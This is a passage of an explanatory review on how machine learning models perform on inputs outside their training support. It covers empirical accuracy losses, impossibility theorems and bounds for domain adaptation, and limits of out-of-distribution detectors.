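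Extrapolation succeeds when the true function continues beyond the training data in the same way the network does. A ReLU network that learns |x| from data on both sides of zero remains correct at any distance, because the function consists of two straight lines and the data cover part of each. Rocha and colleagues contrast this with a sawtooth of fifty teeth. A ReLU network can represent the sawtooth exactly, but if the training data cover only three teeth, the network will not produce the other forty-seven.

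## How much accuracy is lost in practice, and does broader training data help?

Measured losses range from almost nothing to most of a model's accuracy. To isolate the loss caused by missing inputs, researchers need a group of inputs that was absent from training and a comparison in which nothing else differs. Field data rarely allow this, because a new hospital or country usually differs in several ways.

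### An unseen hospital

Camelyon17 is a benchmark for recognising tumours in microscope images of lymph-node tissue. The training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained classifiers on it from scratch, so no pretraining data could make up for the missing hospital. The standard classifier was right on 95.2% of new images from the three training hospitals and 78.3% of images from the fourth.

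Hospitals stain and prepare their slides differently, and a classifier can come to rely on traces of these differences that predict the label only at the training hospitals. If the fourth hospital's staining produces colours that never occurred at the other three, its images lie outside the training support. Its patients and their tumours may also differ, and the benchmark does not separate these causes. All the test images come from one hospital, so the 17-point loss is a poor guide to the loss at a fifth hospital.

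The loss depended heavily on the learning method. Li, Kumar and Pathak also trained a generative classifier, which learns what the images of each class look like and picks the class that makes a new image most probable. Its accuracy was 98.3% at the familiar hospitals and 90.8% at the new one, so it lost less than half as much from the same gap in the data. Two methods designed to stop classifiers relying on misleading features did worse than standard training, with accuracy of about 66% at the new hospital. Results on this benchmark vary a lot between training runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

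### Faces and skin tone

Researchers get a cleaner comparison when they remove a group from the training data themselves. Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025), in *Frequency Matters*, did this for face recognition, where a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. They trained one model on 1.2 million images, divided equally between faces labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian, and four more models that each lacked one group. The test had 6,000 pairs of photographs per group. On African pairs, the model trained on all four groups was 92.92% accurate, while the model trained without African faces was 80.25% accurate, with nearly three times the error rate.

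This is close to a clean support shift, since the test pairs, the network and the training settings were the same. But removing a group also shrank the training set by a quarter, which may explain part of the lost accuracy. The group labels are also coarse, so some African faces probably resemble faces that stayed in the training set.

The effect can be much smaller for an easier task. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, labelled 16,256 images by perceived ethnicity and sex, then trained a face detector, which only has to find where the faces are. Leaving one ethnic group out of training had a limited effect for most groups. The exception was Black faces, which the detector already found less often than others. Leaving them out widened the differences between groups more than leaving out any other group did. Most of what a detector needs to find a face is probably common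 to all groups, so the other groups' images can largely make up for the missing ones. The evidence is modest because one person did all the labelling and about 71% of the images show White people.

Low accuracy for a group does not prove that the group was missing from training. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified the gender of 1,270 faces. All three were least accurate for darker-skinned women, but the test could not show whether gaps in the training data were the cause. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) notes that common training sets consist of celebrities and lean towards light-skinned people. It also tests hair length as a possible cause, because most of the misclassified dark-skinned women had short hair. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) cites experiments in which skin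 type by itself had a minimal effect.

Accuracy does not always fall steadily as inputs become less like the training data. *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022) describes classifiers of skin disease trained only on the lightest skin types. Accuracy on neutrophilic dermatoses, a group of inflammatory diseases, fell from 31.1% on intermediate skin to 24.3% on the darkest skin, while accuracy on psoriasis rose from 49.5% to 75.3%. Both skin groups were absent from training, so skin tone alone cannot explain the pattern. Skin tone may affect the appearance of each disease differently, or the test images may differ in difficulty.

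### Maps of unsampled regions

Mapmakers often extend labels from places with good surveys to places without them. *Scalable Geospatial Data Generation Using AlphaEarth Foundations Model* (2025) trained models on a vegetation map of the United States and applied them to Canada. The table shows the best accuracy in each test area.

| Test area | 13 vegetation classes | 80 vegetation classes |
|---|---|---|
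| Southern United States | 68% | 48% |
| Southern Canada | 69% | 40% |
| Western Canada | 83% | 68% |

Accuracy did not fall across the border with 13 classes, but with 80 classes it fell by eight points in one of the two Canadian areas. However, Canada was missing only from the labelled data. The models used compact features from AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google DeepMind model that produces them from satellite data from around the world. Western Canada may also be easier to classify, for example if a few kinds of vegetation cover most of it.

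A larger drop in accuracy is not necessarily better evidence of a support shift. On FMoW, a benchmark of satellite images, Li, Kumar and Pathak's standard classifier scored 51.1% under familiar conditions and 27.5% in the worst region on images from a different period. The difference therefore combines at least three things: the choice of the worst region, the change over time and any gap in coverage.

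*Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World* (2025), on the crop-mapping system WorldCereal, runs a more direct test by excluding whole countries, such as Spain, from both training and validation and testing only on them. A random split of fields would leave most test fields with neighbours in the training set.

Gaps in the training data can also lead to blanks on a map. *The first global agricultural field boundary map at 10m resolution* (2026) gives each predicted field a confidence value and by default hides those with low values. In the Beauce region of France, a country with plenty of training data, this filter kept every predicted field. In smallholder regions that look unlike the training data, it may hide real fields. The filter avoids some false boundaries, but a user could mistake the blanks for land without farms.

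### Tests on conditions that training already covers

Many published tests of generalisation would not reveal losses like these. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews 212 studies that added knowledge of physics to models that detect faults in machines and batteries or predict when they will fail. Some of the studies reported that this helped models generalise to other loads, speeds or temperatures. According to the review, most of this evidence comes from conditions that were held out of training but lie within the range of the training data. Hardly any study directly tested genuinely new conditions or machines.

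Suppose a model is trained on bearings running at many speeds between 1,000 and 2,000 revolutions per minute, but none near 1,500. A test at 1,500 uses a speed missing from the training data, but those data include both slower and faster speeds. A good result at 1,500 would be weak evidence that the model would be accurate at 4,000 revolutions per minute.

Braun and colleagues raise a related problem with simulated training data. If a simulator supplies examples at 4,000 revolutions per minute, the model may well do better at that speed than one trained on real data alone. The improvement is useful if the simulator is accurate, but it comes at least partly from wider coverage, so it does not show that the method can extrapolate.

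*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the training data actually cover supposedly new test data. It used more than 700 tasks in which models predict a property of crystals, mostly the energy of forming them from their elements. Each task removed a whole group from training, such as all materials containing magnesium. Accuracy was often surprisingly high. In one database, a neural network explained over 95% of the variation in 85% of the tasks that left out one element. Boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, did so in 68%.

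Li, Rubungo and colleagues then checked whether the test materials lay close to training materials in the features that the models used. Earlier work had cited one test, on materials with five or more elements, as evidence of an emergent ability of deep learning. They found that 92% of the materials in that test lay in regions well covered by training. By contrast, when they excluded oxygen compounds from the training data in another database, 87% of those compounds fell outside the covered region. The model explained almost none of the variation among that 87%, but over 90% of the variation among the other oxygen compounds.

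An element can be missing from the training data without leaving a gap in the feature space. Most of the models represented elements by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so a missing element's features often fell between those of elements in the training data. The percentages are approximate because they depend on a two-dimensional projection of the features and a chosen density threshold.

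These experiments also show that a larger dataset does not necessarily help. When hydrogen was the missing element, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 1,000,000 materials made the average error on hydrogen compounds about five times as large, even though the error on familiar kinds of material kept falling. The extra data had strengthened a bias that was wrong for hydrogen. Variety seems to matter more. *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction* (2026) reports that, as a database of optical materials grew, success on unseen materials rose with the number of distinct materials and not with the number of records. The database's pipeline also changed between versions, so this result is suggestive but not controlled.

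### Removing image styles from web-scale data

Pretraining on very large datasets is the most ambitious way to add variety. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes how broad pretraining makes many new settings more familiar to a model, but can also make the model look robust only because the benchmark resembles the pretraining data. To separate these two effects, researchers have to control what goes into pretraining.

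Much of this work concerns CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions to match pictures with text. It classifies an image by choosing the class name that fits it best. CLIP does far better than earlier models on sketches, paintings and other renditions of objects, long a standard test of generalisation from photographs. But its training images, collected from the web, include many such renditions.

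Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) separated natural images from renditions in a collection of 200 million. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of these labels to train classifiers that sorted the collection. This produced sets of 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong type from the test sets, then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images.

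| Training set (57 million images each) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural images, 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

A model trained only on natural images was less than half as accurate on renditions as a model trained on a random sample of images. The natural-only model did slightly better on natural images, so it had not simply learned less about the objects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. The natural-only model was about 0.4 times as accurate as the random-sample model on most of the rendition tests at every size.

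The natural set probably still contained some renditions. The sorting classifier was correct for 98% of the images it classified as natural in one labelled sample and 95% in another. One to three million of the 57 million images may therefore be renditions or ambiguous cases, and removing them all might lower accuracy further.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, asked whether variety helps with a style that is still missing. They trained CLIP models on smaller datasets of similar size and tested them all on the same sketches:

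- With almost only natural images in training, accuracy was 19.5%.
- With clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles added, but no sketches, it was 30.1%.
- With sketches of the tested classes included as well, it was 44.3%.

The other styles closed about 43% of the gap. But when doodles were the missing style, accuracy stayed poor even with varied training. Kempf and colleagues found that doodles shared few internal features with the other styles, so the model had little to transfer.

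Partial coverage could slightly reduce accuracy. Adding sketches of some classes to the varied training set lowered accuracy on sketches of the other classes from 30.1% to 28.1%. The model may have learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes it has seen sketched. Accuracy rose to 36.9% when the added sketches showed only objects that were not among the possible answers, which supports this explanation.

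### Removing single concepts

In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) removed individual concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, instead of styles. They connected a pretrained image network to a pretrained language model to build models that caption images or answer questions about them. Both parts had already learned the concepts, which were missing only from the paired images and text used to train the connection. They then tested the models on about 100 images per concept.

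A model with 7 billion parameters named the concept in 21.5% of cases when the paired data left it out, compared with 87.3% when the data included it. For a captioning model with 210 million parameters, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%. The larger model described a pizza as a large, round pie and an umbrella as a colourful kite, but it recognised a toothbrush. The scoring was somewhat strict, since an answer counted only if it contained the concept's name.

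The result illustrates the difference between the support of the inputs and the support of the input-label pairs. The image network was trained on pictures of pizzas and the language model on text about them, but the combined model's training data had no example that paired the two. Gideoni and colleagues expect such failures to persist in larger models, because images and text carry different information. Their removal experiments do not settle this, because the larger model did better than the smaller one but the two also differed in design.

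### Pretraining followed by fine-tuning

Developers usually adapt a pretrained model to their task with further training, called fine-tuning. This could in principle fill gaps left by pretraining. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* They used CLIP on five benchmarks, each time fine-tuning on some image sources and testing on another. They divided the test images by how closely CLIP had matched them with their correct labels before fine-tuning.

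The best single method was right on 84.7% of the well-matched images and 57.1% of the poorly matched ones. Some of the gap arises because the poorly matched images are harder. Even models fine-tuned on data from the test source were right on only 75.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of the well-matched images. But the best single method also fell further short of these upper limits on the poorly matched images, by 18.7 points compared with 6.3. On photographs from wildlife cameras, it reached only 63.5% even on the well-matched images, while training on the test source gave 93.4%.

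A poor match between an image and its label does not prove that similar images were absent from pretraining. Teterwak and colleagues found that accuracy depended only weakly on how closely a test image resembled its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data, and much more on how well CLIP had learned to connect the image with its label. Similar images in the training set are therefore not always enough for accurate predictions.

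*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) made CLIP unlearn certain image styles, since retraining it without them would cost too much. Fine-tuning methods that rely on the pretrained weights then showed weaknesses on those styles. A model that has unlearned the styles only approximates one that never saw them, so this is weaker evidence than training from scratch would give.

### Two readings of the evidence

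One interpretation is that pretraining mainly changes which inputs the support covers, so models do well on renditions because their training data include them. Models do much worse when researchers remove renditions from the data. Two other findings support this interpretation: the ratio stays stable as the dataset grows from 4 million to 57 million images, and models lose single concepts that both of their parts had already learned.

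On the other reading, broad training also improves accuracy on inputs that the training data don't cover. The CLIP model trained only on natural images classified 17.8% of renditions correctly, far more than guessing would with so many classes, and training on other styles made sketches easier to recognise. Both effects are real, but coverage contributed more in these experiments. Training on other styles closed less than half of the gap for sketches, and closing the rest required sketches in the training data.

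It is less certain how far this applies to the largest current models. CLIP models typically learn from at least 400 million images, several times the number in the largest controlled experiment. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold at that scale because it was stable across the sizes they tried. Larger collections probably leave fewer regions of the input space empty, but also make it harder to find test images that are certain to be new.

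A developer who knows which inputs are missing may only need to add examples of them to the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Broad pretraining can therefore make a small, targeted set of new examples more useful, even when it does not remove the need for one.

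## Can any learner be guaranteed to be right outside the training support?

No learning algorithm can guarantee better accuracy than guessing outside the training support without an assumption about how the labels there relate to those inside it. The proof is short and holds for any amount of training data. The more useful results concern which assumptions restore a guarantee and how far training data can test them.

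### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose two labelling rules, u and v, agree on the whole training support but give opposite labels in a region D outside it. Any training set that could arise under u could arise under v with the same probability, so the learner returns the same classifier h in both cases. At each point of D, h disagrees with either u or v. Therefore

error of h if u is true + error of h if v is true ≥ q(D),

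where q(D) is the test probability of D. At least one of the two errors is q(D)/2 or more.

In the earlier example, the input runs from 0 to 1 in training and from 0 to 1.25 in use. Let rule u label every input beyond 1 as A, and let rule v label them all as B. Then q(D) = m = 0.2, and every learner has an error of at least 10% under at least one of the rules. Tossing a coin for each input beyond 1 adds 10 percentage points to the expected error under either rule, and no method has a better worst case. Unlabelled test inputs don't help, because their distribution is the same whichever rule is true.

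With K classes, there are K possible labelling rules no two of which agree anywhere in D. A classifier can match only one of them at each point, so its error under the worst of them is at least (1 − 1/K) × q(D). In the experiment by Fang and colleagues with red training digits, K was 10 and q(D) was 2/3, so the worst error is at least 60%. No method can therefore guarantee more than 40% accuracy, about what the methods fitted to the red digits alone achieved.

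It is reasonable to rule out absurd rules, such as one under which a green 4 counts as a 5, but the red digits provide no grounds for doing so. Suppose a developer considers u 90% likely and v 10% likely before seeing any data. The training data are equally probable under both rules, so Bayes' theorem leaves these figures at 90% and 10%, however many examples there are. Answering according to u now gives an expected error of 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% from the gap, and the whole improvement over 10% comes from the prior belief. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao define a general measure of this kind of leftover uncertainty about test labels and prove that it sets a lower limit on the risk of any learner.

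The argument applies to learners that must always answer. A classifier that is allowed to decline can avoid these errors by giving no answer in D.

### Full support compared with a gap

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems that isolate the effect of missing support. Both assume infinitely many possible inputs that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, two labels, no noise, and a true rule that belongs to a known list.

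The first theorem requires a finite list and a training distribution that gives every input positive probability. Some learner can then reach any desired accuracy, with any desired probability short of certainty, from a finite number of examples. The same number is enough for every rule on the list. This works because any two rules differ somewhere, and training examples will eventually come from there. If the list has M rules, and each pair differs on a region with training probability at least α, the chance that n examples fail to separate some pair is at most

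M(M − 1)(1 − α)^n.

With ten rules and α = 1%, 746 examples bring this below 5%. With α = 0.01%, it takes about 75,000. With α = 0, the formula gives 90 for every n, so it sets no limit.

The second theorem requires at least three rules and a test distribution that gives every input positive probability. Yang and colleagues prove that there is then a training distribution on which every learner can fail, even though the distribution can produce infinitely many different inputs. For some fixed error level above zero, and for every learner and sample size, at least one rule on the list makes the error exceed that level with probability at least one half.

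To find such a distribution, take any three rules. With only two labels, at least two of the three must agree at each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. Training examples drawn only from those inputs cannot tell that pair apart. Two rules would not be enough for the theorem, because they might disagree at every input, and then a single example would distinguish them.

The second theorem is consistent with some gaps being harmless. If all the rules on the list differ from one another inside the training support, the learner can identify the true one and be right everywhere. A gap causes errors only when at least two candidate rules fit the training data and differ in the gap. A shorter list can therefore make up for missing data if it includes the true rule.

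### Which pairs of assumptions are enough

Research on domain adaptation, which uses labelled data from one distribution to train a model for another, often assumes covariate shift. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined whether this assumption is enough. They allowed the learner any number of labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs. They also considered two other assumptions, both of which depend on H, the set of classifiers the learner can choose from.

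One is that the two input distributions are close. Any two classifiers h and h′ in H disagree on some region. The distance compares the probability of that region in training and in use, and takes the pair with the largest difference:

d(p, q) = 2 × max |P_p(h ≠ h′) − P_q(h ≠ h′)|.

It runs from 0 to 2. The other assumption is that a single classifier in H does well on both distributions. Its combined error is

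λ = min [error of h in training + error of h in use].

Earlier work had already shown that every classifier h in H satisfies

test error ≤ training error + d/2 + λ,

where "training error" means the error over the whole training distribution. With a training error of 2%, d = 0.06 and λ = 0.03, the test error is at most 8%. Ben-David and colleagues showed that neither d nor λ can be dropped in favour of covariate shift.

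| Assumptions | Enough for a guarantee? |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift and small λ | No |
| Covariate shift and small d | No |
| Small d and small λ | Yes |

In both failing cases, there are distributions such that, for every learner and every sample size, some labelling rule gives the learner an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half.

In an example for the second row, 1,000 training points and 1,000 test points alternate along a line, and the points within each set are equally likely. H contains the threshold classifiers, which give one label below a cut-off and the other above it. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and an interval can contain at most one more point of one kind than of the other, so d is only 0.002. All training points have the label 0, while the test points might all be 0 or all be 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases because the two sets have no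 point in common. Whatever labels the learner predicts for the test points, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%.

Assuming that λ is small removes the problem. If the test points were all labelled 1, no threshold would fit both sets, and λ would be close to 1. So if λ is small, nearly all test points must be labelled 0, and the learner succeeds even though m is 1.

The first row fails for a different reason. Suppose the test inputs all come from a stretch of the line that has only 1% of the training probability, and again fall between the training points there. A classifier can then mislabel the whole stretch while adding one percentage point to its training error. Two thresholds with low training error may label the stretch differently, one as 0 and the other as 1. λ is then small whichever threshold is right in use, but the learner cannot tell which to choose.

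The bound is weak when hypotheses in H can disagree on inputs missing from training. In the example with inputs up to 1.25, thresholds at 1 and 1.25 disagree exactly on the part outside training, which has probability 0 in training and 0.2 in use. So d/2 is 0.2, and with a training error of 2% the bound is at least 22%. This is no better than the 21.6% obtained by counting every answer beyond 1 as wrong. Developers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but estimating λ requires test labels.

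### Overlapping supports with too few examples

A learner can also fail when the supports overlap completely. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, studied a case that seems very favourable. Covariate shift holds, and every input is at least half as likely in training as in use, so m is zero. The learner also knows that all test inputs have the same label, and a single labelled test example would reveal which one.

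Even so, the learner may need an enormous amount of data. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the limit. Let N be the number of possible inputs, s the number of labelled training examples and t the number of unlabelled test inputs. No algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if

s + t < √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) N),

where ε + δ is below one half. With a trillion possible inputs and ε = δ = 0.1, the two samples together must contain at least 775,000 inputs. Black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels number 2^784, which raises the requirement to about 10^118.

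Suppose the training inputs are drawn uniformly from all N possible inputs, but the test inputs come only from an unknown half of them. Every input in that half has the same label, 0 or 1, and the rest have the other label. The training labels are an even mixture of 0s and 1s, and the test inputs have no labels, so the learner can tell which label belongs to the test half only if the same input appears in both samples. If N is a trillion and each sample contains 100,000 inputs, the expected number of such matches is 0.01.

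Let C be the smallest value of p(x)/q(x) over the test inputs, where p is the training density and q is the test density. Ben-David shows that the test error of any classifier is at most its error on the training distribution divided by C. With C = 1/2, an error of 1% on the training distribution guarantees a test error of at most 2%. If C is above zero, an algorithm that learns the training distribution ever more accurately as it gets more data therefore also learns the test distribution. Under a support shift, C is zero and the bound gives no guarantee, however low the training error is.

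### A bound with a separate term for the gap

Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017) give the gap its own term in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*. They consider a collection of two-class classifiers, called voters, each with a weight. The method labels each input using one voter picked at random according to the weights. PAC-Bayes theory studies such collections.

Pick two voters at random. Let d_q be the probability that they disagree on a test input, and let e_p be the probability that both are wrong on a training input. When two voters disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so the error of a random voter is always half the disagreement plus the joint error. The simplest version of the bound is

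test error ≤ d_q/2 + β × e_p + η.

Here β is the largest importance weight inside the training support. The general version replaces β with an average over powers of the weights and adjusts e_p accordingly. The last term, η, is the probability that a test example falls outside the training support, multiplied by the highest error rate of any voter there.

In the example with inputs up to 1.25, every importance weight between 0 and 1 is 0.8. If e_p is 1% and d_q is 6%, the first two terms add up to 3.8%. The gap has probability 0.2, so η can be as high as 20%. The error is then guaranteed only to be at most 23.8%, and most of that comes from the gap. η also covers the case where all voters agree on a wrong label beyond 1, which would make d_q misleadingly low.

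Labelled training data are enough to estimate e_p, and unlabelled test inputs are enough to estimate d_q. Under covariate shift, density estimates for the two sets of inputs can approximate β and the probability of the gap, although density estimation becomes difficult with many features. Without covariate shift, these estimates may miss part of the gap, because Germain and colleagues define support on input-label pairs. In the blood-test example, unlabelled inputs would not reveal that healthy 70-year-olds are missing. The highest error rate in the gap cannot be estimated without labels from there, so the only safe value is 100%.

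The value of η also doesn't depend on the voters' weights, so no choice of weights can reduce it. The training algorithm that Germain and colleagues derive from the bound works on the other terms and assumes that η is small.

### Assumptions that extend the labels

If the learner knows a limit on how quickly the label probabilities change, it can infer the more probable label for some distance outside the training support. The score of an input is the probability of class A minus the probability of class B. If the score is 0.6 at the edge of the support and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, it stays positive for at least 0.6/2 = 0.3 units. With the edge at 1, A remains the more probable label up to 1.3, which covers all the test inputs, since they extend only to 1.25. If the score can change by 4 per unit, the guarantee ends at 1.15, and 8% of the test inputs lie beyond it.

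Training data can show that such a limit is wrong, if two known scores differ by more than it allows, but they can't show that it holds in the gap, where the score may change more steeply than anywhere in training. Ben-David considers the strict form of this assumption, applied directly to the labels, unrealistically optimistic because it requires a clear space between the classes. A weaker form, which allows abrupt changes near a small share of inputs, leads to a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each test input the label of the closest training example. With k features and n training examples, part of the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/(k+1)), so halving that part with 10 features takes 2,048 times as many examples. That part is also divided by a version of C that compares the probabilities of whole regions, so the bound gives no guarantee if an entire region is missing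 from training.

Assuming a formula with a few unknown parameters can extend the labels much further. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, presents a theorem for the case where the same formula and parameter values hold in training and in use. If the training data determine the parameters, the extra loss in use is of order

tr(I_q I_p⁻¹)/n,

where I_p and I_q are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely inputs from each distribution pin down the parameters. Take a straight line fitted to noisy numbers, with training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The trace is 2 if the test inputs have the same distribution and 14 if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The extra loss is then seven times as large, but it still shrinks towards zero as n grows, although all test inputs are outside the training support.

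Developers can check from the training inputs whether the parameters are determined. They can also test the formula within the training range, but a good fit there doesn't show that the formula holds outside it, as Aguilar and colleagues' sine and polynomial illustrate.

Additive structure helps when the individual features are familiar but their combination is new. Suppose the log-odds of a disease are −3 for people with neither of two risk factors, −2 for those with only the first and −1 for those with only the second. Nobody in the training data has both. If the effects add up, the log-odds for people with both are

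−2 + (−1) − (−3) = 0,

or a probability of 50%. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) describes this kind of extrapolation as straightforward, but points out that an additive model cannot include interactions. If the two factors are especially harmful together, the estimate is too low, and only data on people with both would reveal it. The training data must also vary the factors separately. If everyone has either both or neither, the data don't show how much each factor contributes.

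Limiting the complexity of the rule can also be enough for a guarantee. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Yang and colleagues cite a result that if an automaton with at most s states can compute the rule, the labels of all strings up to length 2s − 2 determine the labels of all longer strings. For five states, length 8 is enough. But no computable formula gives a sufficient length for the linear context-free grammars, a richer family of rules. A learner also can't confirm the limit on states from short strings, since a larger automaton may give different labels only to longer strings.

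In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) propose a regression method that uses the noise in the data to learn about a function beyond the edge of the support. They note that in the usual model, y = g(x) + noise, two increasing functions g can agree throughout the training range and differ by any amount outside it. If the noise is instead added to the input, so that y = g(x + noise), the outcomes for training inputs at the edge of the range depend on g beyond that edge.

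For example, suppose the training inputs end at x = 1 and the noise is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3, so its 90th percentile is 0.24. If g is increasing, the 90th percentile of the outcomes at x = 1 is g(1.24), which is also the median outcome at x = 1.24. The learner can find the value 0.24 within the training range by measuring how far x must increase from one point for the median outcome to equal the 90th percentile at that point.

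This assumption is easier to test than most. If it holds, the percentile curves are copies of one another shifted sideways, whereas noise added to the output of g would shift them up or down. Training data can show which pattern fits better, except when g is a straight line and the two patterns coincide. But the data cannot show that the same pattern continues for inputs beyond 1.

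## Can a single input be recognised as lying outside the training support?

Detectors often recognise inputs that look nothing like the training data, but no method in common use reliably recognises inputs from a region of a familiar class that the training data miss. Ideally, a detector would check whether the training density at an input is zero, but a finite sample cannot establish this. Practical detectors therefore compute something easier, such as a distance, a confidence or an estimated density.

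### Scores and thresholds

Out-of-distribution detection scores each input and flags it if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, define out-of-distribution inputs as those outside the training support, and assume that they make up an unknown share of the inputs a model receives in use. Developers rarely have examples of such inputs, so they usually set the threshold on held-out data, often at the value that lets 95% of that data through. This keeps the false alarm rate at 5% but does not limit how many out-of-distribution inputs also pass.

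Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random outside input as less familiar than a random inside one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also report the share of outside inputs that pass at the threshold that 95% of inside inputs pass. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured this share for 14 image classifiers, with ImageNet as the familiar data and three other image collections as the outside data. When they used the classifier's confidence as the score, 66.5% of the outside images passed on average.

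In the example with inputs up to 1.25, 200 of every 1,000 inputs in use fall outside the training support. A detector with these error rates would flag 67 of them, along with 40 of the 800 inputs inside. More than a third of its flags would be false alarms, and it would miss 133 outside inputs, which the model would answer as usual.

### Estimating the support directly

The one-class support vector machine comes closest to the actual question. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, start from unlabelled examples and a number ν between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. They look for a simple region S such that a new input from the same distribution falls outside S with probability at most ν. The score is

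f(x) = Σ α_i k(x_i, x) − ρ,

which is positive inside S and negative outside it. The kernel k measures how similar x is to the training example x_i. A common choice is exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²), the same function as in the radial-basis-function network, which fades faster the larger γ is. The algorithm chooses the weights α_i and the offset ρ by trading off the smoothness of f against the number of training examples with a negative score, which never exceeds a share ν of the total. Many of the weights usually come out as zero, so the score depends on only part of the training set.

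S differs from the support. With ν = 0.05, up to 5% of the training examples fall outside S by design, and these may be rare but legitimate inputs. The result also depends heavily on γ. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, all examples have equal weight, and the threshold is set so that 95% of them pass. With γ = 1, the average kernel value is 0.395 in the middle of the gap and 0.375 at the outer edges of the data. The threshold is 0.391, so the detector accepts the whole gap. With γ = 100, the average in the middle of the gap is close to zero, so the detector flags it. With a far larger γ, the accepted region would shrink to a tiny area around each training example, and the detector would reject most new inputs drawn from the training distribution. The developer has to choose γ without any examples from the gap.

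Distances between pixel values are also a poor guide to the content of photographs, so detectors for images usually use the features that a trained network computes.

### Distance in the model's features

Let z(x) be the features of an input in one of the network's hidden layers, usually the last. Let μ_c be the average features of training class c, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features around these averages. The Mahalanobis score is

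s(x) = −min_c (z(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ.

A lower score means a greater distance from the nearest class. The factor Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation according to the usual spread in that direction. For two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of 2 units adds 1 to the distance along the first and 16 along the second. Other detectors use the distance to the nearest training examples instead of the distance to the class averages.

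These scores depend on the input only through its features, so an input outside the training support gets the same score as a training example with the same features. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.537. The network had learned to separate cats from vehicles, which did not require features that distinguish cats from dogs.

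Li and colleagues also trained an oracle to find out how much of the error comes from the features themselves. The oracle is a linear classifier that learned from the features of both inside and outside images, information that no real detector has. With four networks trained on ImageNet, even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet images from those in ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs of other classes. They call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method, but it is the limit only for a linear rule on last-layer features. A more flexible rule or an earlier layer might do somewhat better.

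The distance formula adds further errors because it also counts features irrelevant to the particular gap. Keeping only the directions that best separated the inside images from a given outside collection raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and of plants and animals, so a developer who doesn't know what is missing can't tell which directions to keep.

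### Scores from the output

The simplest detector uses the largest class probability, so it flags inputs on which the classifier has low confidence. Another common choice is the energy,

E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)),

where f_c(x) is the logit of class c. Higher energy counts as less familiar. Two inputs with logits of 9 and 4, and of 6 and 1, both get a confidence of 99.3%, but their energies are about −9 and −6. Energy therefore keeps information about the size of the logits that confidence discards.

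Both scores measure how strongly the network responds with one of its known classes. That response can be strong far from the training data. A small network that had learned to distinguish cars from trucks confidently labelled many dogs as trucks, and its confidence on the dogs looked the same as on real trucks. The response can also be weak on familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show several objects, so more than one label is reasonable. Li and colleagues found that output scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

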